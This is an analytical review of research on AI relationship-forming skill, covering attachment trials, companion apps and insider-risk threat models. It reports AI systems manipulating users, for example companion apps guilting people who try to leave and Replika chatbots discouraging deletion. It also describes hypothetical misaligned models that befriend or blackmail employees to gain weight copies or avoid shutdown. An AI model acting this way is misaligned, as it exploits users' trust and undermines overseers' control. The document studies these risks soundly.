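# Relationship-forming skill as a possible dangerous capability of advanced AI

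## What relationship-forming skill is and why it might be dangerous

Relationship-forming skill is the ability to build and keep a person's trust, affection or loyalty over repeated contact. Good nurses and salespeople have a lot of it, and conversational AI systems now have some too. Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner to talk to, have drawn tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert survey of the research. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system with enough of this skill could help cause a catastrophe by winning over someone whose job gives them the access to bring it about. A catastrophe here means deaths on a very large scale or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

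A relationship can change how someone responds to the same request. Suppose an engineer at an AI company can send files out of a secure network only if a colleague also signs off. One evening, a stranger messages her to ask her to skip the second signature. The message says that an urgent safety test needs a file outside the network that night and that her colleague is on a plane. She refuses easily and forwards the message to the security team. Now suppose the same message comes from an AI assistant that she has worked with and confided in for a year. It has been right about most technical questions, it talked her through her divorce, and it knows things about her that her sister doesn't. She may well refuse again, but she will probably look for a charitable explanation first, and refusing will be harder for her.

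Since the wording is identical, if the second request is more persuasive, the reason must be the year before it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) calls persuasion acute when it takes minutes or days and gradual when it takes weeks or months. In its scenarios, gradual persuasion often makes later acute persuasion easier. The year could also make the request less persuasive, because someone who knows an assistant well is better placed than a stranger to notice that a request is out of character.

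### How it differs from persuasion, deception, bribery and blackmail

The stranger's message is a one-off attempt at persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments that a person can weigh and come to endorse, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding. Researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins, and a long relationship makes it harder to tell. A year of correct answers is a decent reason to trust an assistant's next answer, but a much weaker reason to trust it about skipping a security rule. If an appeal to the engineer's gratitude hides that difference from her, the influence has become manipulation because it bypasses or weakens her reasoning.

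Deception gives the engineer a false belief, for instance that her colleague is on a plane. Bribery and blackmail need no false belief at all. As Levy and colleagues put the difference, incentives change the situation a person is responding to, while persuasion changes what the person believes about a situation that stays the same. An engineer can take a bribe from someone she despises. (Usage varies. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, use "manipulation" as the umbrella term for incentives, persuasion and deception together, which is wider than the usual sense.)

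A relationship can make each of these methods easier. People are less likely to check a friend's lie than a stranger's, and a confidant knows which bribe would tempt them. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI that draws compromising information out of an employee over many trusting conversations and then uses it as blackmail. The employee's affection helps the AI get the information, but the AI no longer needs it when making the threat.

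### Why people want the skill

Teaching, nursing and therapy go better when the learner or patient trusts the practitioner, and much the same seems to be true of software. *CompanionSim* (2026) lists mental health support and companionship among the common uses of chatbots. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that people rehearse difficult conversations with an AI before having them with a relative or a boss, and that AI companions can relieve isolation. It also says that developers get a biased picture, because the data they train on shows satisfaction and engagement immediately but barely captures effects on users' relationships years later.

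Relationship-forming skill is harder to restrict than knowledge of nerve agents without making a model less useful. Almost no user will notice if a model refuses questions about nerve agents, but a model without warmth, tact or memory of past conversations would be a worse tutor and assistant. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that measures against manipulation will reduce beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses.

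The danger of the skill depends mostly on who directs it, at whom, and what the targeted person has access to. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) makes the general point that a model's risks depend on who uses it, what other systems it interacts with and how open it is to misuse, as well as on its capabilities. A retired man who talks to his companion app all day may come to serious harm. He may lose money, or lose the habit of dealing with people who disagree with him. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes this second kind of harm, in which someone used to a frictionless partner finds human relationships harder to sustain. But he can't leak the design of a pathogen, while a laboratory technician with only a mild trust in her assistant might be able to. The number of attached users is therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, since nearly all of them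 have no dangerous access.

### Who might use it, and on whom

Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI as a tool. For example, a foreign intelligence service might set up a friendly assistant to win the engineer's trust, and wait a year before asking her for anything. Dassanayake and colleagues define a misaligned AI as one that acts on its own to pursue a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. If training left a system with a strong tendency to keep its current project running, it might, without human instruction, build a relationship with the engineer who schedules shutdowns. The two cases could look exactly alike to her.

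Loss of control is a further step, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This would happen if the engineer copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to servers her company can't reach, and the system kept running there and resisted every attempt to stop it. A misaligned system is a less serious problem if its developer can still switch it off.

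The engineer is an insider, a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, secrets or decisions. Some writers also apply the word to software. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI agents that run a company's research as holding a privileged "insider" position. The worry about relationships, however, concerns human insiders. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a worked example of an AI safety argument with British guidance on insider risk, and found that the example did not consider the malign influence an AI might have over employees. Under the guidance, harm can come from staff and an AI working together, whether or not the staff realise it.

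A capability is something a model can do. An assistant has the capability to win a volunteer's confidence, for example, if it succeeds when testers instruct it to. Propensity is how often a model attempts a behaviour, whether or not the attempt works. A model may often show relationship-seeking behaviour, such as telling stories about itself, simulating emotion or showing signs of care, without winning anyone over. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures attempts and success separately. It measures propensity by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and efficacy by how far participants' beliefs or behaviour change compared with people who only read information cards.

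A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, distinguishes these tests from "alignment evaluations", which test how inclined a model is to cause harm. It gives strong manipulation skills as an example of a capability that could pose extreme risks. To test relationship-forming skill, evaluators might have volunteers talk with a model every day for a month, then have the model ask them to break a harmless rule they had promised to keep. The results could lead a company to add safeguards, because some companies tie them to capability levels.

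### From conversation to catastrophe

Put together, the worry is a claim about a chain of events:

contact → attachment → compliance → a harmful act by someone with access → severe harm

Attachment means a bond that shows in reliance, a wish for more contact and distress at separation. Whether it is the same as attachment between people is disputed, but the chain doesn't depend on that. Compliance means doing what the AI, or the person behind it, asks.

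Every link in this chain can fail. Plenty of people use an assistant daily without becoming attached to it. Someone who would miss a chatbot badly may still refuse to lend it money or give it a password. A willing employee may be stopped by a required second signature, an alarm or a sceptical manager, and most successful breaches lead only to an expensive week of work for the security team. Levy and colleagues divide the middle of the chain into smaller steps: the person and the AI have to discuss the matter, the AI has to attempt persuasion, the attempt has to change the person's mind, and the resulting decision has to take effect. An attempt can even backfire, because a bad argument may put a human overseer on guard.

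Researchers have studied attachment to AI systems directly, including in a month-long trial, but there is much less evidence that attached people act against their own interests or duties. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people with critical access talk to the same system and 100 of them become attached. If one in a hundred attached people would break a serious rule on request, and safeguards stop half of the attempts, asking all 100 would produce 0.5 successful breaches on average (100 × 0.01 × 0.5). If only one in ten thousand would do it, the average would be 0.005. Better measurements of attachment can't show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

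Asking is also risky for the attacker. In the first version, 99 people refuse, and any one of them could end the attempt by reporting it to the security team. A careful attacker would approach very few people and choose them well, which takes judgement about people as well as charm.

Attachment to an AI can also lead people to act without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that as emotional attachments grow stronger, some people may try to remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons. This would not require misuse or misalignment.

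### Where the worry came from

People noticed early on that users can become attached to chatbots. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

The fear that an AI might talk its way out of human control has a separate history, in arguments that don't depend on people feeling affection for the AI. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, traces the fear to a 2002 discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of whether people could keep a very advanced AI "in a box". It also recounts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that training a model on long real-world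 tasks involving other people will reward it for gaining power, including influence over what people do, because such influence helps with almost any task.

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit that did not represent government policy, brought the two concerns together. According to its section on loss of control, an AI would need both the disposition to actively reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The paper lists early signs of this capability, including a companion chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that had quickly built trust and intimacy with users. One user called himself "happily retired from human relationships". The paper concludes only that such intimacy "could potentially be used to manipulate users." An annex reports that some people thought future models would likely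 be effective at manipulating users into carrying out physical tasks.

The phrase "feigned intimacy", which people often attach to this passage, comes from the headline of Gizmodo's *AI Could Lull Humans Into a False Sense of Complacency*, which called the idea one of the paper's odder dangers and compared it to the film *Her*. The evidence in the passage was slight. A study of chatbot users and one man's remark support the claim that people become attached, but the only support for the claim that attachment leads to manipulation is a footnote about romance scams. Nearly 70,000 people reported such scams to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2022, with losses above $1 billion. That is good evidence that affection can make people act against their own interests, but the scammers were human, and the victims mostly gave away their own money, not their employers' secrets. The UK government paper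 itself described the capabilities of 2023 as too weak to pose significant risks of this kind.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that lasting relationships create a distinct problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Conventionally, people specify or demonstrate their goals and then give feedback on how well the system meets them, which assumes that the goals already exist and don't change. But someone who has grown fond of an assistant may come to want different things and judge its behaviour more kindly, so the relationship can alter both the goals and the feedback. The paper defines socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI with human goals while taking into account how the person and the AI influence each other.

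Kirk and colleagues are concerned about "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses emotional and relational cues to get longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since people know how to look out for deliberate deception.

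Kirk and colleagues name three features that close relationships share: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. In early 2025 most AI systems still began each conversation afresh. Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation and the ability to carry out tasks for users to add the missing features. If they are right, studies of political persuasion that look at a single exchange may understate what a system can do in a long relationship.

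Their argument is conceptual and uses consumers as examples, but one part of it bears directly on loss of control. Safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can modify them or shut them down without resistance. Some chatbots from the companion company Replika dissuaded users from deleting the app. Other users grieved when companion services closed, and such grief can make people reluctant to switch a system off even if the system does nothing to resist. Consumers rarely have a say in whether a company keeps a model running, but some of its employees do. Later in 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues applied the worry to these employees, with scenarios in which a misaligned model wins the trust of staff who can widen its permissions or copy its weights.

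## How conversation with an AI produces attachment

Five features of a chatbot could plausibly make someone attached to it. The chatbot may have human-like cues, such as a sense of humour or a claim to have feelings. It may reveal a little more about itself each time, prompting the user to do the same. It may show signs of care, for instance by asking how a job interview went. It is available at any hour, and it may remember what the user said last week. All five also help friendships between people. It is hard to tell how much each one contributes to attachment to a chatbot, because they usually occur together.

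### A four-week trial

The best evidence on their combined effect comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025), a randomised trial that recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a chatbot that behaved like an eager new friend, and others got one that stayed distant.

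To control this behaviour, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is writing. If *a* is the activation at that layer and *v* is the vector, the model continues its calculation with

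*a* + λ*v*

where the multiplier λ sets the dose. At λ = +1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, at λ = −1 the researchers subtract a copy, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as it normally would.

Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. For example, if a user mentioned a promotion, the AI might say in the warm reply that it was thrilled and recall a proud moment of its own, while in the cold one it might offer congratulations and ask what the user needed. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely. The researchers then applied it at five settings, from −1 to +1, to Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model whose weights Meta had published.

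The researchers steered the model instead of using a simpler written instruction to be warm or cold, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with a written persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent.

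At the warmer settings, the model was also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. Average scores on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a setting, a topic (their own emotional lives or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier sessions. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions. The researchers did not randomise people between one session and a month of sessions, so that comparison is weaker evidence than the others.

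The table gives the average for the two warm settings minus the average for the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood (perceived understanding) | +10.34 |
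| Wishing to talk to it between sessions, and using its advice or information (reliance) | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness are statistically significant, though those in reliance and comfort in sharing are only barely so. The differences are also modest. The six-point gap in sadness is between users of a deliberately friendly chatbot and users of a deliberately cold one, and the gap between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary assistant is probably smaller. But averages can hide a few people with much stronger feelings, and an attacker who needs one loyal employee would care mostly about those few. A trial with a cross-section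 of paid adults is not a good way to find them.

Participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot at every setting, averaging 68 out of 100 overall. In Dassanayake and colleagues' blackmail scenario, an AI first has to get an employee to confide in it. The trial suggests that an AI may not need to be very charming to do this.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner for some of these outcomes. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy. This difference was about three times the effect of a warm chatbot, and it grew over the month. Developers can make a model less effusive, but they have much less control over what people discuss with it.

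### Too much warmth puts people off

Attachment peaked at a dose of about λ = 0.5, as did engagement and the wish for future AI companionship. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's jokes but be put off when it talks about having had a childhood.

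Ordinary models are already close to the dose that produced the most attachment, so the decline beyond that dose is limited reassurance for people who worry about ever more seductive machines. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another model, GPT-4.1, score each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved about like the steered Llama at λ = 0.28. If the trend continued, models would first move closer to the dose that produced the most attachment.

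The peak also comes from one rather crude way of adding warmth, since every participant at a given setting got the same amount. A more capable system might learn that one user likes tenderness and another likes teasing, and adjust to each, but the trial did not test this. Kirk and colleagues needed a model whose internal workings they could edit, and by their own account the one they used was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. Current models could have larger effects, though we can only guess how much larger.

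Before the trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 5% had used an app designed for companionship, and many more had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes work at Carnegie Mellon University on the same pattern, in which people who start with writing assignments or practical questions often turn to the assistant for emotional support within days. This matters more for insider risk than companion apps do, because an engineer is likely to have a general-purpose assistant open at work all day.

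### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress.

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because the warm ones had become less appealing and partly because the cold ones had become more appealing. Perceived understanding also fell during the month, by 1.70 points a week across all settings and faster for warmer chatbots. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and somewhat faster for warmer chatbots.

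Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Separation distress would be expected then, so the timing fits a growing bond, but it leaves less evidence of steady growth in the weeks before. The rise may also reflect the slight sadness people can feel when any pleasant routine ends, including one they are paid for.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over time. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this last pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The effect was larger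 when the warm chatbot also talked with people about their emotional lives, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with a cold chatbot that talked about policy.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while his sadness rose slightly counts as showing the dependency pattern, though he may be nowhere near a clinical problem. But the pattern did become more common with the treatment expected to produce it, and the researchers had registered that hypothesis in advance.

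People may say they are sad out of politeness, so the trial ended with a test of behaviour. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, but 44% chose it. They had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one.

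The 44% covers every warmth setting, including the cold ones. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm chatbots, but a fair number also did so to the coldest, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant. Some people say goodbye to a machine out of habit or curiosity. After parting from the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

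Even so, a month of conversation with a warm chatbot had no discernible effect on loneliness, mood or social connection. People felt slightly better right after a session, but that effect shrank too. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for much longer, surveying 1,182 of them and reaching 439 again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The study was not an experiment, and most of the original users did not return for the second survey. About a quarter of those who did had stopped using chatbots altogether, which means many of these bonds don't last.

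The trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. Most participants still thought that AI is not really conscious, but those who used a warm chatbot moved 4.93 points towards thinking that it is. A single session had no clear effect on this belief. The shift is small, but believing that AI can suffer would give people one more reason to protect a system without being asked.

### Human-like cues

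The steering vector simultaneously added humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. Separating their effects requires other studies, most of which are weaker.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries. The researchers varied a chatbot's design characteristics and how sociably it talked. People rated the most human-like version about 0.4 points higher on the human-likeness scale than the least human-like one, with positive effects in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The more human-like design did not consistently increase engagement or trust. A chatbot can therefore seem more like a person without becoming more trusted, and which cues help may depend on the culture.

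People can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is human. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. So reminding someone that the assistant is only software may have little effect if they already know it.

Voice is another human-like cue. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a separate four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. The form and subject of the conversation both influenced emotional dependence, and people who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive at the start became more dependent. This suggests that someone choosing whom to befriend could use a short questionnaire to identify people who are more likely to become dependent.

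### Self-disclosure, and closeness to a stranger

Self-disclosure has the best evidence of the five, from two experiments that compared closeness to an AI with closeness to a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, *Communications Psychology*, 2026) used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions that become more personal. The 492 participants, university students recruited in Germany, spent about fifteen minutes typing answers, reading a partner's answer to each question after giving their own.

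Participants read prewritten answers instead of talking with a live partner. For half of them, the answers came from other students, who had written them earlier in a laboratory. For the other half, PaLM 2, an early Google language model, had generated six fictional students and their answers. Participants then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely to heavily overlapping.

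When everyone believed that the partner was human and the questions were personal, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human answers (4.48 against 3.85 on the nine-step scale). With small talk, the human answers scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would do better in every case, and best on emotional subjects.

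The researchers attribute the result to self-disclosure. On a measure that counts words about the self, emotions and social life, the AI's answers to the personal questions scored 38 and the human ones 32. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and disclosed more to them in return. But the link between a partner's disclosure and closeness was weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in closeness. It was also only a correlation, based on just twelve sets of answers that differed in other ways too.

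The headline result makes the AI look slightly better than it should. The human partners had to answer each question within 90 seconds, for a stranger whose replies they hadn't seen, so they had no chance to be good listeners. The AI's disclosures were also invented, and an assistant that is honest about what it is could not claim to have had a student flat or a difficult father.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. This lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and people wrote shorter answers. But closeness to an AI partner still rose by about one step on the scale during the fifteen minutes, even when participants knew it was an AI. An employee who talks to a company assistant also knows that it is an AI, and the assistant can apparently build closeness despite this disadvantage.

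Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money. Nearly half of the players gave the maximum, so the game could not be used to distinguish between groups, and the researchers left it out. The published result is about how close people said they felt.

Over a longer period, the ranking seems to depend on the product. According to Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital technology, Replika users in one study rated their AI companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. But people choose Replika because they want a companion, and some may already have had few close relationships, so the comparison cannot show that the app caused the difference.

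### Signs of care

Signs of care are harder to isolate, because a supportive reply usually answers something the user has just disclosed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how people write and feel about their AI companions, found that users expressed dependency after they confided a problem and received support. One user told a companion that his wife was cheating on him, and it answered by asking his name. He wrote back that he felt it wasn't listening. The lapse hurt him because he had come to expect care, whereas a similar lapse by a search engine would only have been annoying.

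Loneliness and distress seem to strengthen the effect. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a 2022 study by Xie and Pentina, who found that distressed and isolated Replika users could form attachment bonds when the chatbot gave them emotional support and a sense of security. The British trial recruited a cross-section of adults, most of whom presumably weren't in that state. Its averages may therefore understate the effect on an employee going through a divorce and overstate it for a contented colleague who uses the same assistant to fix code.

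### Constant availability

Users often mention availability when they explain why they turn to AI for emotional support. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who used general-purpose AI for this purpose at least once a week. All 24 mentioned convenience. They valued fast replies and being able to talk when no friend or therapist was free. One said that the AI was "there whenever I'm in trouble". Participants also worried less about privacy and social awkwardness than they would have with a person.

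People plausibly confide more in an AI that is available at any hour, but neither the diaries nor the British trial can settle the question. The diaries come from people who had already made a habit of confiding in an AI and would naturally praise the convenience. The trial gave every participant one short session each weekday, so if availability matters much, it understates what happens when someone can start a conversation at any moment. However, a company can also change an always-available product overnight, and *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when it does.

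### Memory

Memory had surprisingly little effect in the British trial, given how much friendships seem to depend on it. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their feelings and the advice it had already given. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without memory. But memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their mental health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (2.98 points) and AI seem somewhat more conscious (4.53 points).

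The users whom Volpato and colleagues studied described the opposite. They gave familiarity that grew out of personalisation as one of their main reasons for trusting the AI. Both findings could be right, because people don't always know why they trust something and can mistake warmth for memory. In the trial, warm chatbots without memory seemed 13.2 points more personalised than cold ones. Memory may also have an effect only over more than four weeks, or when more is at stake than in short conversations on set topics. The trial didn't test an assistant that recalls a year of someone's work, health and family troubles, which is far more than a page of summaries can hold.

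### When the user tries to leave

Some companion apps also make it harder to end a conversation. An app can use a goodbye as a sign that the user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

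The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, the wellness app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't need them. Because the simulated user was always new, the rates may not apply to established users. The rates also don't show whether anyone designed the replies or the models learned them in training.

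De Freitas and colleagues tested whether an AI companion's reply to a farewell can keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. When the companion answered with a polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them, they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

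Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained part of the extra messages people sent after manipulative replies in general. The people who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more, and guilt had no measurable effect. In three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many people were just being polite. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

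The farewell study mostly shows that a chatbot can hold a near-stranger's attention for another minute, though it is often taken as evidence about attachment. The teaser kept people longest. If people had stayed out of affection, the emotional plea should have worked better than the teaser, and ten more minutes of acquaintance might have strengthened the effect. De Freitas and colleagues allow that guilt might matter in longer and more intimate relationships, which they did not test. Their last experiment asked people how they would react to an app that sent these messages. People said they would be more inclined to quit and to warn others if the app pleaded or used coercion. They minded the teaser least, and it did not have this effect, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

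### Whether the bond is attachment

Much of the research calls these bonds attachment, but some psychologists think it uses the term too freely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. The review uses classic attachment theory, in which a person wants to stay near a true attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, feels safe enough because of it to explore, and suffers when separated from it.

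By this standard, liking a chatbot or using it every day isn't enough to count as attachment. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that they don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One was a survey of students who used Replika, 90% of whom felt moderate to high social support from it, but a person can also feel supported by a helpline without being attached to it.

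The reviewers had lost the logs of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they don't claim is complete. They also found only that attachment is unproven, not that it doesn't happen. Harvard D3 presents a nearly opposite view, in which AI companions are "hyper attachment objects". On this view, they combine personal, responsive attention with instant access and little risk of rejection, so they may trigger human attachment behaviour more strongly than pets or celebrities do, and in some respects more strongly than a human partner does.

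The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales of AI dependence can mix up emotional dependence with ordinary practical reliance. The British trial has a version of this problem, since its reliance score combined wanting to talk to the chatbot between sessions with having used its information or advice. Someone can follow a chatbot's recipe without being attached to it.

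Of the four functions, the trial gives the strongest evidence for distress at separation, since people reported sadness and many gave up time for a goodbye. The wish to talk between sessions is some evidence that people wanted to stay near the chatbot. Comfort in distress is more doubtful, because participants could talk to it only in scheduled sessions, not whenever they were upset. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot made anyone feel secure enough to try new things. The trial therefore provides about half the evidence that the strict definition requires, with far better controls than most earlier research.

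The strict definition matters most for a request that could get an employee fired or imprisoned. Mild fondness presumably wouldn't be enough to make her comply, but a bond with all four functions might be. The trial included some small tests of influence, such as conversations about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

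## Whether trust in an AI turns into doing what it asks

People can be attached to an AI and still refuse its requests, or do what it asks without feeling anything for it, as drivers do when they follow a satnav's directions. Researchers therefore have to measure attachment and compliance separately.

Compliance matters more for catastrophic risk, because a leaked file does the same damage whatever the employee felt about the AI that asked for it. The relevant measure is the difference between how often people would carry out a request from an AI they are attached to and how often they would carry out the same request from an unfamiliar one. Suppose 3% of engineers would skip a security step if an unfamiliar assistant suggested it, and 4% would if they loved the assistant. The relationship would add little, and the company should mostly worry about engineers' willingness to take security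 advice from any assistant. If the figures were 0.1% and 4%, the relationship would account for nearly all of the problem.

The difference presumably also depends on the request. Installing a free app takes a minute, while someone who leaks a secret can lose their career. Nearly all the experiments so far use requests closer to installing an app.

Transcripts of conversations with AI companions also suggest that users can trust an AI without being attached to it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* distinguishes "parasocial trust", in which a user treats the AI's personal advice as credible, from "emotional deference", in which the user lets the AI settle a question such as whether they are overthinking a worry about their partner. Both were among the most common signs of risk. Distress about losing the AI appeared in only two transcripts, though repeatedly in each. Perhaps most users had no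 reason to mention such distress, but many of them took the AI's word on personal matters without showing any.

### How romance scammers divide the work

The most direct evidence that an AI can turn trust into compliance comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance-baiting scams. In these scams, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text message for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

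In scam operations, low-level workers usually find and befriend targets, following scripts and a playbook. Once a target seems to trust them, they pass the account to senior staff, who handle the investment and take the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding and befriending targets. (The paper's summary gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division.) Since that work consists of scripted text conversation, the researchers think language models could take over most of it.

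AI had begun to take over the work but was far from doing all of it. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies, but none reported a fully automated friendship. Trafficked workers still cost less than a model, and insiders said syndicates left the final stage to their most skilled people because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

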